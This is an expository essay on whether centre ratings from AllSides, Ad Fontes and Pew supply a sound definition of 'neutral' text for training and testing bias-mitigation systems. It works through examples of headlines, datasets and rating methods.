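# What neutrality should mean when bias is removed from text: centre media ratings and bias-free writing

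## Why removing bias requires a definition of neutral

In research on news and language, bias mitigation means rewriting or summarising a text to make it less biased. Several research groups have built systems that do this automatically, but before they can train one, they have to decide what a neutral text looks like. Many rely on ratings from organisations such as AllSides, an American company that places news outlets on a scale from left to right, and treat text from outlets rated as centre as neutral.

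An immigration raid shows the difficulty. In August 2019 agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrested about 680 people at food-processing plants in Mississippi. Liu, Jia and Vosoughi (2021), in *A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity*, print three headlines about it, each with a political label:

- NPR, liberal: "ICE Arrests Nearly 700 People At Agriculture Processing Plants In Mississippi"
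- CBS, neutral: "ICE rounds up hundreds of undocumented workers in immigration sweeps in Mississippi"
- Breitbart News, conservative: "ICE Arrests 680 Illegal Aliens in Largest Single-State Raid in U.S. History"

Liu and colleagues take Breitbart's "illegal aliens" as a sign of hostility to the immigrants and NPR's "people" as a softened term. They don't comment on the CBS wording, but editors chose that too. "Undocumented workers" mentions the job and plays down the legal offence. "Rounds up" and "sweeps" make the operation sound indiscriminate, while NPR and Breitbart both use the plainer "arrests". Other readers may weigh these words differently, but it is hard to see the CBS headline as the unbiased version from which the other two depart. If anything, NPR's headline is drier than CBS's.

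Liu and colleagues took the label not from the headline but from a survey of news audiences, in which "neutral" corresponds to an audience with mixed political views. Pew Research Center, which ran that survey, notes that a similar one covering 30 news sources looks only at each source's audience and does not sort the content by political lean. Raters who do look at content have placed CBS elsewhere. AllSides has rated CBS "Lean Left" since 2017, including when this headline ran, according to its *Has CBS News' Bias Moved Right Under Bari Weiss' Leadership?* (2026). Media Bias Fact Check's *CBS News* (2016), which its editors revised in April 2026, now rates the outlet "Right-Center" because of decisions under CBS's new leadership. All these ratings are of CBS or its audience, not of the words "rounds up".

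### Kinds of bias

Slant is which political side a text favours and by how much. Bias is the broader term, and researchers classify it by where it appears in the text.

Lexical bias is bias in the choice of words. When the Trump administration held back military aid to Ukraine, one outlet wrote that the aid was "stalled", while others wrote of a "hold". Both words describe the same event, but "stalled" sounds worse.

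Informational bias lies in the choice of facts. *In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) defines it as tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of the people in the story. Such information can be entirely true and neutrally worded. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (van den Berg and Markert, 2020) gives the example of a report on Mike Huckabee's entry into the presidential race, which included a sentence saying he had been Arkansas's longest-serving governor. Annotators marked that sentence as biased because it flatters him in an announcement of his candidacy. The same sentence could count against him in an article about ageing Republican candidates losing touch with younger voters.

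Framing bias is the combined effect of the two on how a reader understands an event. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) compares headlines about Trump calling the "fake news media" the enemy of the people. A left-rated outlet wrote that he "renews attacks on press" and added that CNN had just received another suspected bomb. A right-rated outlet wrote that he "rips media for biased reports". The first headline leaves readers thinking about danger to journalists, while the second leaves them thinking about journalists' failings.

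Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *The Media Bias Taxonomy* and found no precise, shared definition of media bias. They use "framing bias" only for subjective wording, which is close to what Lee and colleagues call lexical bias. Two systems described as removing framing bias may therefore be designed to remove different things.

The difference matters because wording appears to be the smaller part of the problem. Fan and colleagues had annotators read 300 articles from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, three on each of 100 events, without knowing which outlet had published each one. The annotators marked 1,727 biased passages, and 72% of them were informational. The researchers' explanation is that journalists consciously try to avoid loaded language but can still let a slanted selection of facts through, on purpose or by neglect. Nearly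 half of the informational passages were inside quotes, where the opinion belongs to a source but the reporter chose the source.

### Levels of judgement

People judge bias in outlets, articles, sentences and words. A judgement at one level is some evidence about the others, but it is not conclusive.

Rating an outlet takes less work than rating its articles, since one judgement covers thousands of them, and researchers often copy an outlet's rating onto everything it publishes. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much error this introduces. Of the 34,737 articles they collected from AllSides, 1,080 (3.11%) had a label different from their outlet's. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) cites that figure and calls the inaccuracy acceptable.

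The figure is probably too low. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, who built a test set from AllSides articles, describe the political labels in it as inherited from outlet ratings, and warn that these can misplace individual articles. If many of the labels that Baly and colleagues collected arose in the same way, their comparison largely sets a rating against itself. The annotators who worked for Fan and colleagues offer a harder test, because they did not know the outlets. They also judged the leaning of whole articles, and van den Berg and Markert tabulated the results:

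| Outlet | Right-leaning | Centrist | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| New York Times | 15 | 54 | 31 |
| Huffington Post | 10 | 52 | 38 |

More than half of the articles from the Huffington Post, the most liberal of the three outlets, were rated centrist. But when annotators ranked the three articles on an event against one another, they put Fox on the liberal side or the Huffington Post on the conservative side in only 17 of the 100 sets. So the outlet ratings predicted fairly well which of two articles would lean further left, but much less well whether a given article leaned at all.

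An article's label is also an unreliable guide to its sentences. In the same data, 14.1% of the sentences in centrist articles carried informational bias, only slightly less than the 15.8% in right-leaning articles and 16.8% in left-leaning ones. One plausible reason is that leaning is a net measure, so an article that contains an unfair aside about each party can still be labelled centrist.

A sentence can also be biased when none of its words are, as the Huckabee example shows. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that graded short statements by their share of biased words, with up to 10% counted as low bias, 10–30% as medium and anything above 30% as high. This rule is sensible for a study of wording, but it would give the Huckabee sentence a score of zero, and "low bias" would be wrong as a description of the whole sentence.

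Judgements about outlets can also carry over to sentences when researchers assemble a dataset. *MBIC* (2021), a collection of news sentences, labelled a sentence biased or impartial when more than half of the annotators did. Agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *MBIC* took most of its biased sentences from liberal and conservative outlets and used centre outlets mainly for unbiased ones. *MBIC* warns that this does not mean centre outlets use loaded words less often, but a program trained on such a collection could easily pick up that assumption.

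### Two mitigation tasks

A rewriting system takes a single headline or article that leans one way and returns a version that does not, with the content intact. In the simplest case, it replaces "stalled" with "put on hold". This suits lexical bias because, as Fan and colleagues point out, an editor can swap a loaded word and keep the meaning of the sentence. Rewriting mostly cannot remove informational bias, because a system given only one account cannot detect what that account leaves out, and if it must preserve the content, it must preserve the slanted selection too.

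Summarising turns several texts about the same event, usually one each from the left, the centre and the right, into one short account. Lee and colleagues want that account to keep the important information and carry as little framing bias as possible. *Mitigating Media Bias through Neutral Article Generation* (2021), an early attempt, reports that most of the bias its system removed was informational, while the share of purely lexical bias hardly changed. According to the paper, biased information is often extra detail that only one side includes, so the system can detect it by comparing opposing articles. Loaded words are harder to detect this way because they are short and appear in sentences that are otherwise fine.

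Treating the overlap between left and right coverage as neutral is already a definition of neutrality, even if nobody has stated it. This definition can exclude the most important fact in a story if only one newsroom reported it, and comparing the coverage won't reveal a fact that every newsroom left out.

Both tasks need a definition of neutral twice. During training, a system needs either neutral examples to imitate or another program that checks whether its output is neutral. Afterwards, its builders need a way to measure whether it worked. If training and testing rely on the same assumption about what neutral means, the test cannot reveal a mistake in that assumption.

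Liu and colleagues worked with two sets of articles. In one, neutral meant a centre label from AllSides, and in the other, it meant that the outlet had a mixed audience. The program that guided their system during training learned from these labels. They trained a separate program for the automatic test, so that the system would not be tested by the same program that had guided it, but this second program also learned from labels of this kind. A rewritten headline counted as a success if the second program classified it as neutral. If the "neutral" outlets tend to write "rounds up", a system that inserts "rounds up" moves closer to the target in training and scores higher on the test. Liu and colleagues also used a different kind of check, asking human readers to judge the output.

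Lee and colleagues state that a centre rating does not guarantee freedom from bias, and they train instead on the AllSides roundup, a short summary that the company's staff write for each event. They also measure bias against the roundup. Their automatic score ignores every word of the system's summary that also appears in the roundup and adds up how emotionally charged the remaining words are. They have a fair reason for this, since a report on a riot needs the word "riot", but it also means that a loaded word does not raise the bias score if the AllSides writer used it too.

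### Whether a measure fits its name

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains it with socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher might use income as a stand-in, and the results are mostly believable, since a chief executive ranks above a barista. But an artist with a large inheritance and hardly any earnings would rank near the bottom. Even if the income figure is accurate, reading it as the artist's status is a mistake.

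An outlet's centre rating is a proxy for bias-free text, roughly as income is a proxy for status. It is related, easy to obtain and often gives believable results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies this idea to tests of language models, lists several ways to check a proxy. One is to ask whether the test covers every important part of what it is meant to measure. A score that counts only charged words fails this check for news, because much of the bias lies in the facts. Another is to compare the measure with other measures of the same thing.

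Comparing a measure with others can reveal a flaw only if the others do not share it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers count a new arrest as a new offence, although police arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones. Its scores would probably agree well with those of other tools that rely on arrests, which would hide the problem. Similarly, two programs that learned "neutral" from outlet labels would probably agree with each other, which would hide any flaws in the labels.

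A bias score can also improve because a text contains less information, which has little to do with neutrality. Lai and colleagues had language models answer questions from left, centre and right articles, and tried to make the answers less biased. The most forceful method, applied to an older model, Llama-2-7B, cut biased facts from 7.9% to 2.6% of the facts in an answer. But the answers also included only 23% of the useful, non-partisan facts, down from 45%. They attribute the drop in bias mainly to the answers containing far less information of any kind.

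Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who seem to disagree about formulas for fairness often hold different ideas of what is fair, which is a disagreement about values. Disputes about neutrality look similar. Ad Fontes Media's *CBS News Website Bias and Reliability* explains that on the company's scale, which runs from −42 on the left to +42 on the right, a score near zero can mean minimal bias, an equal balance or a centrist bias. Baly and colleagues use the last meaning, so their centre class holds articles biased towards a centrist ideology, not articles without political bias. A system trained on such articles would learn to sound centrist. Would that count as removing bias, and if not, what should the target be?

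## What a centre rating measures

Many of the labels that researchers treat as "neutral" come from AllSides, so how the company rates outlets as centre has partly determined what those researchers' systems aim for. AllSides sorts outlets into five categories and gives each outlet a score from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right). Center covers scores from −0.99 to +0.99. On either side of it, Lean Left and Lean Right cover 1 to 2.99, and Left and Right cover 3 to 6.

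### How AllSides rates an outlet

AllSides relies mainly on two methods, a public survey and a panel review. In the survey, people rate an outlet's content without knowing where it came from. For the survey reported in *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), AllSides staff collected ten pieces of content per outlet, made up of top headlines from two different days and its main stories on two national news events. They removed the branding and asked 438 people, who had stated their own political leaning, to place the source in one of the five categories. AllSides averages the answers within each political group and across the groups, and adjusts for the groups' unequal sizes. Survey scores run from −9 to +9 rather than −6 to +6, but the centre band is the same.

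Respondents of every leaning put CBS News in Lean Left, but they disagreed about *The Hill*, a Washington political news outlet. Those on the right placed it in Lean Left, while those on the left and in the centre placed it in Center. Its average was −1.15, just outside the centre band.

A panel review, which AllSides calls an editorial review, involves six to nine people, with equal numbers from the left, the centre and the right. AllSides says the panellists first read the outlet separately and form a private opinion. They then meet, compare what they found and try to persuade one another. Finally, each picks a number between −6 and +6. AllSides averages the numbers within the left, centre and right groups, then averages the three results. If all the panellists present think the final result misrepresents the outlet, they can agree on a different number.

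The panel considers wording, photos, choice of stories, omissions and whom the outlet quotes. It has no scoring rubric, because AllSides believes that fixed weights for each element would introduce their own bias. The company also says that no "accurate" measure of media bias exists.

In February 2026 AllSides (2026) announced a quicker kind of review. Staff randomly pick 15 headlines and seven full articles from several days of an outlet's homepage. Six reviewers score them separately, and AllSides averages the scores, giving the articles more weight. *The Bulwark*, a site critical of Donald Trump, was the first outlet reviewed this way. Its rating moved from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57, a shift of at least four and a half points on a twelve-point scale. A dataset built a month earlier using AllSides ratings would have labelled the site as right-leaning.

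AllSides says its ratings reflect "the average judgment of all Americans", but it often follows its panel when the panel and the survey disagree. In one survey, 792 people gave the *Wall Street Journal* an average of −2.76, close to the far edge of Lean Left. The middle half of their answers ran from −5.89 to −0.71. The panel then found only minor slant, and AllSides kept the newspaper at Center. AllSides (2023) reports that surveys also pointed to Lean Left for CNBC and Axios. CNBC stayed at Center after three reviewers looked at it, while Axios moved out of Center after a full review. According to AllSides (2025), 623 Americans rated the news in *The Epoch Times* as Center, but two panel reviews put it just inside Lean Right.

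There is good reason to trust the panel more, since it sees the homepage, the photos and up to six months of coverage, while survey respondents see ten items. But for outlets near the boundary between two ratings, the choice of method can decide whether the label is "Center".

Some ratings rest on much less. An initial rating can come from a single AllSides reviewer who looks through an outlet and reaches a general conclusion, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis. The company therefore publishes a confidence level with each rating. A dataset that copies only the category omits the confidence level.

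### The disclaimer and the stricter certificate

A Center rating from AllSides means only that a source does not *predictably* tilt to one side. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019), published that February and updated in May 2025, explains in its current version that such a source is not necessarily neutral, unbiased, reasonable or even credible. An outlet can qualify because it shows little bias, because its bias falls equally on both sides, or because its bias is inconsistent. It may also leave out important perspectives. One of the company's examples is an influencer who supports both gun ownership, a right-wing opinion, and universal healthcare, a left-wing one, and who need not be neutral about either.

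Researchers have had this warning since December 2020, when Julie Mastrine, then the company's marketing director, said in an article that centre outlets "might not even be accurate". Poynter (2021), an American journalism institute, later republished the article.

AllSides makes a stronger claim only for outlets that it calls "Certified Balanced". A newsroom buys an audit, which normally includes a survey and a full panel review. According to AllSides, the outlet must score within ±0.9 in the survey, ±0.7 in the review and ±0.6 overall. Reuters, which AllSides placed at −0.8 when it introduced the meter, would be rated Center but could not be certified with that overall score. The certification panel must also agree unanimously, and it can reject an outlet that meets all three limits if it finds sensationalism or "extreme bias on both sides". This veto implies that a score near zero does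 not rule out those problems.

An outlet can earn the certificate by giving equal room to left, centre and right perspectives, so even a certified outlet's text may still be biased. AllSides notes that lacking clear leanings does not make an outlet "totally unbiased".

### Two other ways to land in the middle

Ad Fontes Media, whose scale runs from −42 to +42, starts by rating individual articles. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, by Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, describes the method as of July 2026. One left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst read each article. They judge the political positions it advocates, its language, and its choice and omission of topics. If their scores lie within eight points of one another, the company averages them. Otherwise the analysts discuss the article, and if they still disagree, a second panel takes over. An outlet's overall score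 comes from at least 15 articles, with extra weight on those that are strongly biased or unreliable.

The middle band runs from −6 to +6 and is officially called "Middle or Balanced Bias". Otero and colleagues avoid the words "neutral" and "unbiased" because they think all content has some kind of bias. They say content can score near zero because it is minimally biased, balanced, centrist or unrelated to politics.

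The *National Enquirer*, an American gossip tabloid, was rated in the middle because most of its articles were not political and so scored at or near zero. Much of its website is celebrity news, often unsubstantiated rumour, according to Ad Fontes Media's *What Does it Mean if a Source has a ‘Middle/Balanced’ Bias?* The *New York Times*, at −7.81 in Ad Fontes Media's *The New York Times Bias and Reliability*, falls outside the middle band. A researcher who took "middle" to mean neutral would therefore keep the *Enquirer* and exclude the *Times*.

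Ad Fontes Media scores reliability separately from bias, on a scale from 0 to 64, and the *Enquirer* does badly on it. Its *Certified Reliable News Sources* describes a badge for outlets that score at least 36 for reliability and less than 12 points from zero for bias. The *Times* meets both conditions, with a reliability score of 40.83.

Pew Research Center's labels depend even less on the text. *At 100 Day Mark* (2021) explains that Pew compares the share of an outlet's audience who are liberal Democrats with the share who are conservative Republicans, counting independents who lean towards either party. If one share is at least two-thirds higher than the other, the audience leans that way. Otherwise, it is "mixed". For example, if 30% of an outlet's readers are liberal Democrats and 20% are conservative Republicans, the first share is only 50% higher than the second, so the audience is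 mixed. At 35% and 20%, it would lean left.

Next TV's *Pew Finds Polarized Coverage of Polarizing President* reports a Pew analysis of coverage of Trump's first 100 days in office in 2017, which also included outlets with politically mixed audiences. Stories gave a positive assessment 31% of the time at outlets with right-leaning audiences, 5% at those with left-leaning audiences and 6% at those with mixed audiences. The mixed-audience outlets may have been slanted against Trump, or reporters may have had little to be positive about in those 100 days. Either way, coverage at the mixed-audience outlets was not halfway between that of the other two groups.

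The *Wall Street Journal* gets a different result under each method. AllSides rates its news Center and its opinion pages Lean Right. Otero and colleagues rate the whole paper as leaning right, in large part because of its opinion section. In Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources*, the average *Journal* reader is just to the left of the average American. These findings are compatible because they concern the news pages, the whole paper and the readers.

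### Why an average near zero is not enough

A centre rating is roughly a claim about an average. Give each article $i$ from an outlet a slant $s_i$, negative for left and positive for right. On the AllSides scale, the claim is then that the average of $n$ articles lies within one point of zero:

$$\left|\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}\right| < 1$$

Freedom from bias requires $|s_i|$ to be close to zero for every article. Each article must also be close to zero on every other kind of bias, including kinds that favour neither the left nor the right. The average slant will then be near zero too, but an average near zero does not show that each article is free from slant, because slants with opposite signs cancel out.

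Here is an illustration with invented outlets and a plain average, which is not AllSides' own formula:

| Outlet | Ten articles | Average slant | Average distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | five at −4, five at +4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | nine at 0, one at −6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

All three outlets would be rated Center, but only A is free of left-right slant. Each of B's articles would be rated Left or Right on its own, so a system trained on them would receive ten slanted texts labelled "neutral". C seems the most realistic case, an outlet that is usually careful but has published one article at the far end of the scale.

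Something close to B exists. Media Bias/Fact Check's *The Moderated Media* rates a website, now offline, "Least Biased" while saying that it "presents biased left and right news". The rater chose this rating because the site selected evenly from both sides. AllSides now has a separate label, "Mixed", for sites that curate articles from across the spectrum, and applies it to itself. This label takes some outlets like B out of Center, but not those that write their own slanted articles in both directions.

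Joe Rogan's podcast was a similar case. In August 2023, Mahadevan, who runs Poynter's media literacy programme and would hesitate to recommend any media bias chart, objected in *A media bias chart update puts The New York Times* that Ad Fontes had placed the podcast closer to the middle than the *Wall Street Journal*. Ad Fontes Media replied in *What the Poynter Critique Misses about the Media Bias Chart* that its analysts had found strongly partisan episodes on both the left and the right, which averaged out near the centre. Most of the *Journal* articles showed little bias, but a few leaned strongly right and nothing offset them. The arithmetic is sound, but it confirms that an outlet with mostly unbiased articles can end up further from the middle than one with strong bias in both directions. Ad Fontes gives extra weight to extreme scores, but this does not prevent them from cancelling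 out if both sides are weighted equally. Ad Fontes Media's *The Joe Rogan Experience Bias and Reliability* has since rated the podcast "Skews Right".

AllSides makes a similar objection to averaging to explain why its panels have no rubric. In its example, a story has a bland stock photo, which scores 0 for bias, and a wildly slanted headline, which scores 8. The average is 4, or moderate bias, but most readers would say the headline outweighs the photo. The same reasoning applies to a slanted article beside several bland ones.

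Different readers' ratings can also cancel out. If left-leaning raters place an article at +2 and right-leaning raters place it at −2, the average is the same as if everyone had found it fair. *The Hill* is a mild case of this disagreement, since its score of −1.15 combines ratings from groups that saw a lean and groups that did not.

Other kinds of bias never enter the average at all, or enter only in part:

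- **Omission.** AllSides panellists compare an outlet with its competitors, so they can notice a story that only one side has covered. If the whole press ignores a subject, such as a distant famine that neither party talks about, there is nothing to compare. Survey respondents are even less likely to notice, because they see ten published items and nothing that the outlet left out.
- **Sensationalism.** AllSides lists this as a type of media bias, but its scale has no place for sensationalism that favours neither side. In September 2025 a panel agreed that sensationalism was the defining bias of the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid. Reviewers on the right thought it more a matter of style than of partisanship. AllSides moved the paper from Right to Lean Right, which is closer to the centre.
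- **A shared centrist outlook.** Imagine an article that presents a compromise budget as the only sensible option and describes its critics on the left and the right as obstacles. It is plainly biased, and it would probably score near zero, because what it favours is the middle of the scale.

The third of these is a problem even without any cancellation. An outlet could publish nothing but articles like the one on the budget and have the same row of zeros as outlet A. AllSides recognises political differences other than left against right, such as localism against globalism, but its meter has only one axis. Henry Brechter, its editor in chief, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the current system is "too confined to the left/right binary" (*Bias Busters*, 2025). The company is developing a tool that would show as many as about ten stances on an issue.

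### Accurate text with a leaning label

We have shown that an outlet can be rated Center without being free of bias. In doing so, we assumed that an unbiased article would at least score near zero. Whether it does depends on the raters, because they report the slant they perceive.

Suppose prosecutors charge six officials from the same party with taking bribes, and a newspaper covers each case plainly and accurately. Every article is bad news for that party, and some readers will see a campaign against it, especially if the cases fill the front page for a month. The paper could balance its coverage by giving less space to the charges or by looking for weaker stories about the other party, but either would make the coverage a worse account of what happened.

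The rating criteria allow this. Among other things, AllSides asks its panellists whether an outlet quotes people on both sides and whether it uses terms that one side disagrees with. These are reasonable questions about a policy dispute, but a side may reject a term because it is accurate, and a settled factual matter may not have a second side worth quoting. AllSides does not judge accuracy, so its ratings cannot distinguish such cases from real slant. It declines to do so on principle, saying that rating accuracy would require it to become a "Ministry of Truth".

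AllSides' review of *The Bulwark* may contain an example. A centrist reviewer noted left-leaning slant where an article described the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 and Trump's denials of the 2020 election result. AllSides does not quote the passage, and its wording may well have been loaded. But both the attack and the denials happened, and a reader who associates any mention of them with the left could rate even a plainly worded account as left-leaning.

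*The Epoch Times* is a clearer example of fair text from an outlet rated as leaning. The panel found little explicit bias in the paper's news writing and judged much of its reporting to be neutral, but still rated it Lean Right because of subtler signs such as story choice, omissions and the terms used for immigration and LGBTQ issues. That rating may describe the outlet accurately, but a researcher who collects neutral text only from Center outlets would discard all of those neutral articles while keeping everything from outlet B.

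### The centre depends on country and period

A left-to-right scale needs a reference point. AllSides uses the judgement of Americans today, while Otero and colleagues use the policy positions of current elected officials in the United States. On their scale, the border between "strong" and "hyper-partisan" bias lies where the median leaders of the two main parties stand. If those leaders change their positions, the same article can receive a different score.

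The middle also differs between countries. In the AllSides example of the influencer, support for universal healthcare counts as a left-wing opinion. In Britain, where the Conservative Party also backs a tax-funded health service, hardly anyone would take it as a sign of left-wing views. Since March 2025 Ad Fontes has judged foreign outlets that mainly cover domestic affairs against their own country's political spectrum. Otero and colleagues report ratings for more than 140 of them, in countries including Germany, France and Canada. This is fairer to the outlets, but a zero in Germany and a zero in the United States now stand for different political positions, and a system trained on "middle" articles from both countries would be trained towards both positions.

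The effect of time is even larger. In *Is the Media Bias Chart…Biased?*, Ad Fontes Media's founder, Vanessa Otero, writes that "even centrism is a type of bias" and points out that Americans once regarded abolitionists as radicals. An American newspaper of the 1850s that demanded an immediate end to slavery would have landed far from the middle of a chart like this one. A paper that recommended further compromise with slaveholders would have landed near the middle, though few readers today would call it unbiased.

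Smaller changes in ratings also matter for datasets. AllSides' *Media Bias* describes the ratings as "fluid and subject to change over time". An Axios article labelled before the outlet's rating changed in 2023 would have counted as Center, but the same article labelled afterwards would count as Lean Left. Researchers who reuse an old dataset also reuse the political judgements that were current when its labels were copied.

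### What the ratings are good for

The ratings are still useful because they are easy to use and cover many sources. AllSides has about 2,400 ratings, and Ad Fontes has fully rated 4,770 sources. Ad Fontes also has a program that scores about 150,000 articles a day. The program's bias scores differ from those of the human analysts by about four points on average, which is small on an 84-point scale but fairly large relative to the middle band, which is only 12 points wide.

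The raters also had a different use in mind, and Mastrine told Poynter that ratings make it easier for people to find different perspectives and read across the spectrum. A reader who wants one article from each side only needs outlets rated left to generally lean further left than those rated right, so an occasional fair or unfair article doesn't matter. The blind surveys suggest that the ratings meet this need for many outlets. Without knowing whose stories they were reading, respondents from every political group placed MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) on the left and *The Daily Wire* on the right.

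Critics of the charts mostly worry that people will read too much into them. Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at Poynter, said that relying on them too heavily could give some consumers "a false level of faith", and that almost every organisation on the chart had at some point failed badly as a source of journalism. McBride would rather people looked at the quality of the reporting. McBride and Tim Groeling, a communications professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, nevertheless praised the two companies' published methods. Otero answered that a graphic has to lose some nuance, and that people who will never study the subject in depth still need a shortcut.

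The Columbia Journalism Review is more sceptical of the business itself. In its article, Joan Donovan, a journalism professor at Boston University, compares some of these organisations to "a referee in a game that has very few rules". The article also notes that AllSides earns most of its revenue from services to clients, including *Newsweek* and the Associated Press, whose output it also rates. AllSides replies that newsrooms pay for an audit before they learn the result, that a certificate brings in no extra money, and that members of the public supply the survey scores. These rules prevent direct payment for a good result, but like any company, AllSides still has an interest in keeping its clients. Outsiders can at least check its decisions against the published survey scores.

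Scholars often use such ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check cites a 2026 study that found the site named in 372 scholarly papers, and asks researchers to apply its data within their "intended source-level scope". Labelling an article neutral because its outlet has a centre rating goes beyond that scope.

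## What close reading finds in centre-rated text

A centre rating does not show how an outlet's articles are written, so several research groups have examined the articles themselves. Some compared how left, centre and right outlets word the same event. Others counted emotional words or asked annotators to mark biased sentences. Text from centre outlets is milder on average, but none of the main datasets gives a reliable figure for how often it is biased.

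### Headlines about the same event

Lee and colleagues built their summarising system, NeuS, on events for which AllSides links to one article each from the left, the centre and the right. To study how framing works, they printed the headlines for three of these events. One was the hold on military aid to Ukraine in 2019:

- Left: "Trump ordered hold on military aid days before calling Ukrainian president, officials say"
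- Centre: "Trump Put Hold on Military Aid Ahead of Phone Call With Ukraine's President"
- Right: "Trump administration claims Ukraine aid was stalled over corruption concerns, decries media 'frenzy'"

Another was the death of Michael Reinoehl, whom police shot in September 2020 while trying to arrest him. They suspected him of killing a supporter of Patriot Prayer, a right-wing group, in Portland, Oregon:

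- Left: "Suspect in killing of right-wing protester fatally shot during arrest"
- Centre: "Suspect in Patriot Prayer Shooting Killed by Police"
- Right: "Portland's Antifa-supporting gunman appeared to target victim, police say"

Lee and colleagues use these headlines to illustrate that "center" does not have to mean completely free of bias. They reason that centre outlets are less tied to an ideology, but their editors still make judgements, and human judgement brings bias with it. That reasoning is sensible, but it would hold even if the headlines had been flawless.

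In the examples, they criticise only the left and right headlines. They call the "corruption concerns" in the right-wing headline on Ukraine speculative and the media "frenzy" tangential, and they note that "stalled" sounds worse than "hold". For Portland, they contrast "suspect" and "protester" with "gunman" and "victim". They identify no biased word or fact in a centre headline, so their analysis shows only that the centre headlines are milder.

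Their analysis can be taken further. The centre headline on Ukraine mentions the hold on aid alongside the phone call, and the connection between the two was central to the accusation that Trump had used the aid to pressure Ukraine's president. The headline omits the administration's explanation. It also drops "officials say", so it presents as fact what the left-wing outlet attributed to sources. An editor could fairly reply that the timing was the news, but that defence applies equally to the left-wing headline.

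The phrase "Patriot Prayer Shooting" in the centre headline on Portland does not make clear whether the group's supporter fired the gun or was shot. The heading that Lee and colleagues print above the three headlines, apparently AllSides' own neutral title, says Reinoehl "appeared to target" a right-wing demonstrator. Of the three headlines, only the right-wing one includes this. If AllSides' title is neutral, the centre headline omits a detail that a neutral account would contain.

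Readers can dispute each of these objections. Lee and colleagues picked the three events as illustrations from a dataset of 3,564, so the headlines cannot show how common such problems are.

### Emotional wording

Counting words across a whole dataset avoids the problem of hand-picked examples. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, did this for the AllSides articles that Lee and colleagues had collected. They used a VAD lexicon, a word list that scores each word for valence (pleasantness), arousal (intensity) and dominance (control). These are their mean scores for arousal:

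| Words counted | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 4.96 | 4.88 | 4.97 |
| Negative words | 2.56 | 2.41 | 2.44 |
| Both | 7.52 | 7.29 | 7.42 |

Centre articles score lowest in every row, and also for valence and dominance. But the gaps are small, with the left only about 3% above the centre overall. Liu, Luo and colleagues compared overall arousal between each pair of groups and found a significant difference between left and centre (p = 0.032, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if the two groups really wrote alike). They found no significant difference between right and centre or between left and right.

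So the test does not separate centre text from right-wing text. The two may still differ, but these data do not show it. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes statistically significant "fingerprints" for left, centre and right. If low arousal were the sign of neutral writing, this test would not justify calling centre outlets neutral and right-wing outlets slanted.

The scores may also partly reflect article length. The positive and negative scores add up to the overall score, which suggests they are totals rather than averages per word. If so, a longer article would score higher than a shorter one in the same style.

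Liu, Luo and colleagues call the centre the "neutral baseline" and chart the left and right as deviations from it. The centre is at zero only because they put it there. If they had put the right at zero, the chart would have shown the left as too emotional and the centre as not emotional enough. They assume that centre text is neutral, and would need separate evidence of this to treat the centre as the correct level. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticise an earlier system for defining neutrality by centre ratings, because a centre stance is not the same as freedom from bias. Their own summarising system, NeutraSum, learns from summaries written by AllSides staff, but the same criticism applies to their baseline.

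The best evidence in favour of centre outlets comes from a measure trained without outlet ratings. In *It's All Relative*, Suresh, Wu and Grossglauser (2023) trained a program to tell which of two versions of a text was more biased, using 895,957 pairs of Wikipedia revisions from before and after an editor corrected a lack of neutrality. When the program ranked news articles about the same event, those from centre outlets scored significantly lower for bias than those from left or right outlets. Reuters scored lowest of the outlets they charted, and *The Hill* also scored fairly low.

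The ranking is relative, so the lowest-ranked article on an event may still be biased. The program also detects little besides subjective wording. The *Washington Examiner*, which AllSides rated Lean Right, also got a low score. When Suresh and colleagues read its articles, they found the bias in how much space it gave to certain views. A centre outlet that slanted its coverage in the same way would also get a low score.

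*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for political leaning. ChatGPT scored opening paragraphs from AllSides' coverage of 9,982 events. Centre outlets scored lower for left-wing polarisation than left-wing outlets did, and lower for right-wing polarisation than right-wing outlets did. These scores support the ordering of the outlets but do not show that the centre articles are free of bias.

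### Sentences that annotators marked

Human readers are needed to find slanted facts. The clearest evidence that centrist text contains bias comes from BASIL, the dataset by Fan and colleagues. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (Chen, Stein and colleagues, 2020) reprints part of a BASIL article that the annotators judged centrist and highlights the sentences they marked as biased. But the annotators were judging the article, not rating its outlet. The *New York Times* is the middle outlet of the three in BASIL, but it falls outside Ad Fontes' middle band.

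Annotators marked 636 passages in the 100 *Times* articles, compared with 573 for Fox News and 518 for the Huffington Post. The *Times* articles were longer, though, and all three outlets had about one marked passage for every four or five sentences. In one *Times* report, annotators marked a quotation in which Beto O'Rourke, a Democrat, accused Trump of trying "ham-handedly" to collude with Russia.

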